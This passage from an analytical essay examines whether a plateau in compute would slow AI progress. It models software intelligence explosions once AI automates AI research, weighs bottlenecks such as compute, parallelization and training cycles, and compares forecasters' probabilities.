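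One objection is that evolution has already trained the human brain. Patel replies that the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model. Evolution more likely found good settings and learning objectives, while the learning happens within a lifetime. Another objection is that people also see, touch and hear things other than speech, which could raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel doubts that this extra data explains the difference, because people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

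Larger models need less data, but scaling up current models could close only a small part of the gap. The Chinchilla formula has separate error terms for parameters and data. When a developer balances the two to save compute, the parameter term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter error, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total error. Since the data term falls as the amount of data to the power 0.28, the model would need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to 10.

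A millionfold gap in data does not imply a millionfold gap in compute, because the brain is also a very large network. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses. If each counts as one parameter, the usual six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for 200 million tokens, about 4,000 times less than Grok 4's training used. If other sensory experience brings the total to 100 billion tokens, the gap shrinks to about 8×. This is a very rough comparison because brains do not train like language models, but it suggests that the room for improvement is much less certain in compute than in data.

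Human learning proves that much better learners can exist, but it gives little help in building one because researchers don't know which features of the brain make it so efficient. Patel also doubts that developers have made much progress on this problem in recent years, since most of the improvement seems to have come from adding more and better data. If so, past software progress is a poor guide to how quickly they could close the gap. Patel says the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem.

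### When AI systems do the research

The strongest case for fast progress on a fixed stock of chips is that AI systems would take over AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this feedback loop could plausibly cause a software intelligence explosion.

In the simplest model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, A. Research effort E is therefore no longer constant, and the growth rate of software, θ · E^λ / A^β, becomes

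growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves, because each doubling adds more research effort than is needed to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. This is the same as saying that r, which equals λ/β, is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays constant, and if r is below 1, it slows.

Feedback makes a large difference even when r is below 1. Suppose that β is 1 and software is improving 3× a year when AI systems take over the research. A thousandfold gain then takes 3.4 years if r is 1.2, 6.3 years if r is 1 and 13.6 years if r is 0.8. Without the feedback, it takes 909 years. Timelines could therefore be fairly short even if r falls slightly below 1, the threshold on which most of the debate focuses.

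Automation would probably also give research a large initial boost. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. OpenAI's compute could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that systems with expert-level research ability will cost about as much to run as today's models.

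Chan and colleagues, who include Eth, Davidson, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, also estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average published estimates from three areas of AI to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and software is then improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. The tenth doubling, which brings the total gain to about a thousandfold, takes 12 days.

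Their λ is above 1, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. If λ is instead 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The value of r matters more, and two of the three 90% intervals behind the estimate extend below 1. The calculation also leaves out limits on compute and data.

Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But they judge that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. In Epoch AI's test, the models struggled to invent a new training method.

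### What could slow the feedback

If compute and labour are complements, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research, so even a workforce of millions would not guarantee short timelines. Suppose the ceiling is six times the initial pace, a figure borrowed from manufacturing, and research reaches it immediately. If software initially improves 3× a year and β is 0.5, a thousandfold gain takes about 9 years. With a ceiling of 32 times the initial pace, it takes less than 2 years. If β is 1, these times rise to about 150 and 28 years.

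Davidson argues in Forethought's report on compute bottlenecks that AI researchers could choose the routes to progress that need the least compute, such as improving the tools around a model or using models to produce better training data. The usual economic formula treats compute as a bottleneck on everything else, whereas he thinks only one of these routes has to work. This is plausible for some improvements, but nobody has shown that any of the routes could deliver a thousandfold gain alone.

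Tasks that AI systems cannot do would also limit the feedback. Tadepalli criticises the simplest model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI systems must become able to do more kinds of research tasks and also become more efficient to run. Even an unlimited number of AI systems would raise research output at most about sixfold over what people produce alone if they can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if they can do 90%. But automating more tasks without making AI more efficient to run only spreads the same computing power over more work.

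An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 from both kinds of progress. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, and the interval around its estimate runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations, an explosion happened 85% of the time when efficiency progress was in the fastest fifth of its range and never when it was in the slowest fifth. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it probably overestimates the chance of an explosion on fixed chips.

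Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that progress is also limited by how far research teams can divide their work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers the factory hired, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has similar delays, since many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but do not make each one finish sooner.

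Researchers must also avoid duplicating each other's work. AI researchers can share code and results instantly, so Trammell expects that automation could greatly increase the number able to work together usefully. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and that number would still be limited at any given time. If a laboratory could run 100 times as many AI researchers but coordinate only ten times as many, its effective research effort would rise only tenfold.

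Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly "parallelization technology" improves, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the conclusion of the simplest model still holds. If it improves more slowly than their number grows but faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without causing it to keep accelerating.

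Past estimates of r cannot settle this question, because human laboratories have rarely had more researchers than they could coordinate. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when additional agents stop helping. He does not claim that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion.

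The time needed to build each new generation of AI also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can become infinite at a finite date, as the simplest model predicts when r is above 1, only if this time shrinks towards zero. The 12-day doubling in the calculation by Chan and colleagues is much shorter than a frontier training run, which can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model through post-training. But a thousandfold gain doesn't require ever shorter generations. If each generation took three months and made software four times as efficient, five generations would produce that gain in 15 months.

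### Where the forecasters disagree

The probabilities in the best-known forecasts are closer together than the forecasts make them sound. Davidson thinks an explosion is plausible because the returns to research look high enough and because he doubts that compute is a hard limit. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's guide, thinks one is possible but less likely than he thought before he studied the evidence on software progress.

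Ho sees the higher estimates of software progress as evidence for an explosion, but scale dependence as evidence against one. He thinks better reinforcement learning environments might still provide large gains without more compute. Davidson expects scale dependence to matter much less.

The probabilities are hard to compare because the forecasters define an explosion differently. Each estimate in the table covers progress after AI systems have taken over much or all of AI research.

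| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Forethought | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware | 10–40% |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Software becomes 100,000 times as efficient in a year | about 15% |
| Tadepalli | Progress keeps accelerating with fixed compute and human staff | 49% |
| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | An explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one | about 60% |
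| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | An explosion fits more than ten years of AI progress into less than one | about 20% |

Ho's estimate falls within Davidson's range for nearly the same event. That event is much larger than a thousandfold gain, so someone could doubt that it will happen and still expect fairly short timelines. At the recent rate of 15× a year, three years of progress increase effective compute about 3,400×, so Davidson and Houlden think an explosion would probably more than cover a thousandfold gap within a year.

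The main evidence for a more pessimistic view is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale, which suggests that a limit on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. But their results describe progress by human researchers, and AI researchers might find better methods.

METR (2026), in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and of compute for training, experiments and inference. It also considers that skills in AI research might improve without other abilities improving much. It finds none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though it doesn't show that such an acceleration is likely.

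### A plateau before or after automation

Most of these estimates assume that AI systems have already taken over the research. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing before then, because people would still have to make the remaining advances.

Suppose automating AI research requires 100 times today's effective compute. On the recent trend, developers would reach that level in 1.7 years. If compute stopped growing now but software kept improving 3× a year, they would take 4.2 years. If all research inputs stopped growing and β is 0.5, they would take 16 years. AI agents would shorten the wait by doing part of the research, though running them would leave fewer chips for experiments. The full feedback loop could begin only once AI research is automated.

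A plateau that began after automation would slow progress less. The laboratory could already run a very large research workforce without depending on hiring, and it would have more hardware. At the latest growth rate of 2.6× a year, a plateau that began two years from now would leave the world's chips with almost seven times as much total computing power as one that began today.

Developers would also have had time to discover which methods work in larger models. Ho suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even though researchers could have thought of the idea. If automating research needs a method that works only in training runs larger than today's, a freeze now could delay automation for a long time, even if progress after automation would be very fast.

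How much an early plateau would matter therefore depends on how close today's systems are to automating research. Chan and colleagues cite a tentative extrapolation in which AI systems complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. It assumes time horizons will keep doubling about every three months, as they have since 2024. Compute was growing quickly over those years, so the forecast does not show that automation would arrive on time if compute growth stopped first.
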